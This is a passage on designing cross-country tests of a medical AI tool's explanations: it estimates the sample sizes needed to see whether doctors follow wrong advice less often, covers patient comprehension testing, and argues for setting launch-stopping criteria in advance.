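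Such a test would be costly but affordable. Suppose doctors follow 60% of wrong advice without the explanation and 50% with it. Researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong advice for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each doctor judged ten cases of wrong advice, the test would need about 80 doctors per country, or 3,200 in all. It could need twice as many, because one doctor's judgements tend to resemble each other.

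With forty countries, about two would probably show a significant effect by chance, so the company should repeat the test in any country that stands out before changing the design there. It should also repeat some tests after several months of use, because doctors may look at the explanation in the first week and ignore it later.

Patients need a different test, in which researchers could ask them to say in their own words what the software did and how they could object. People can understand a word differently even when it is translated well. In a study that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe, people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany agreed that AI in education should be accessible. The Nigerians took "accessible" to mean that the AI's output should be good, while the Japanese and Germans took it to mean that it should adapt to the individual.

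Before testing, the company should decide which results would stop a launch. If doctors in one country follow the tool's wrong advice much more often than doctors elsewhere, the company should fix the display before selling the tool there, even if those doctors say they trust the tool more than anyone else.
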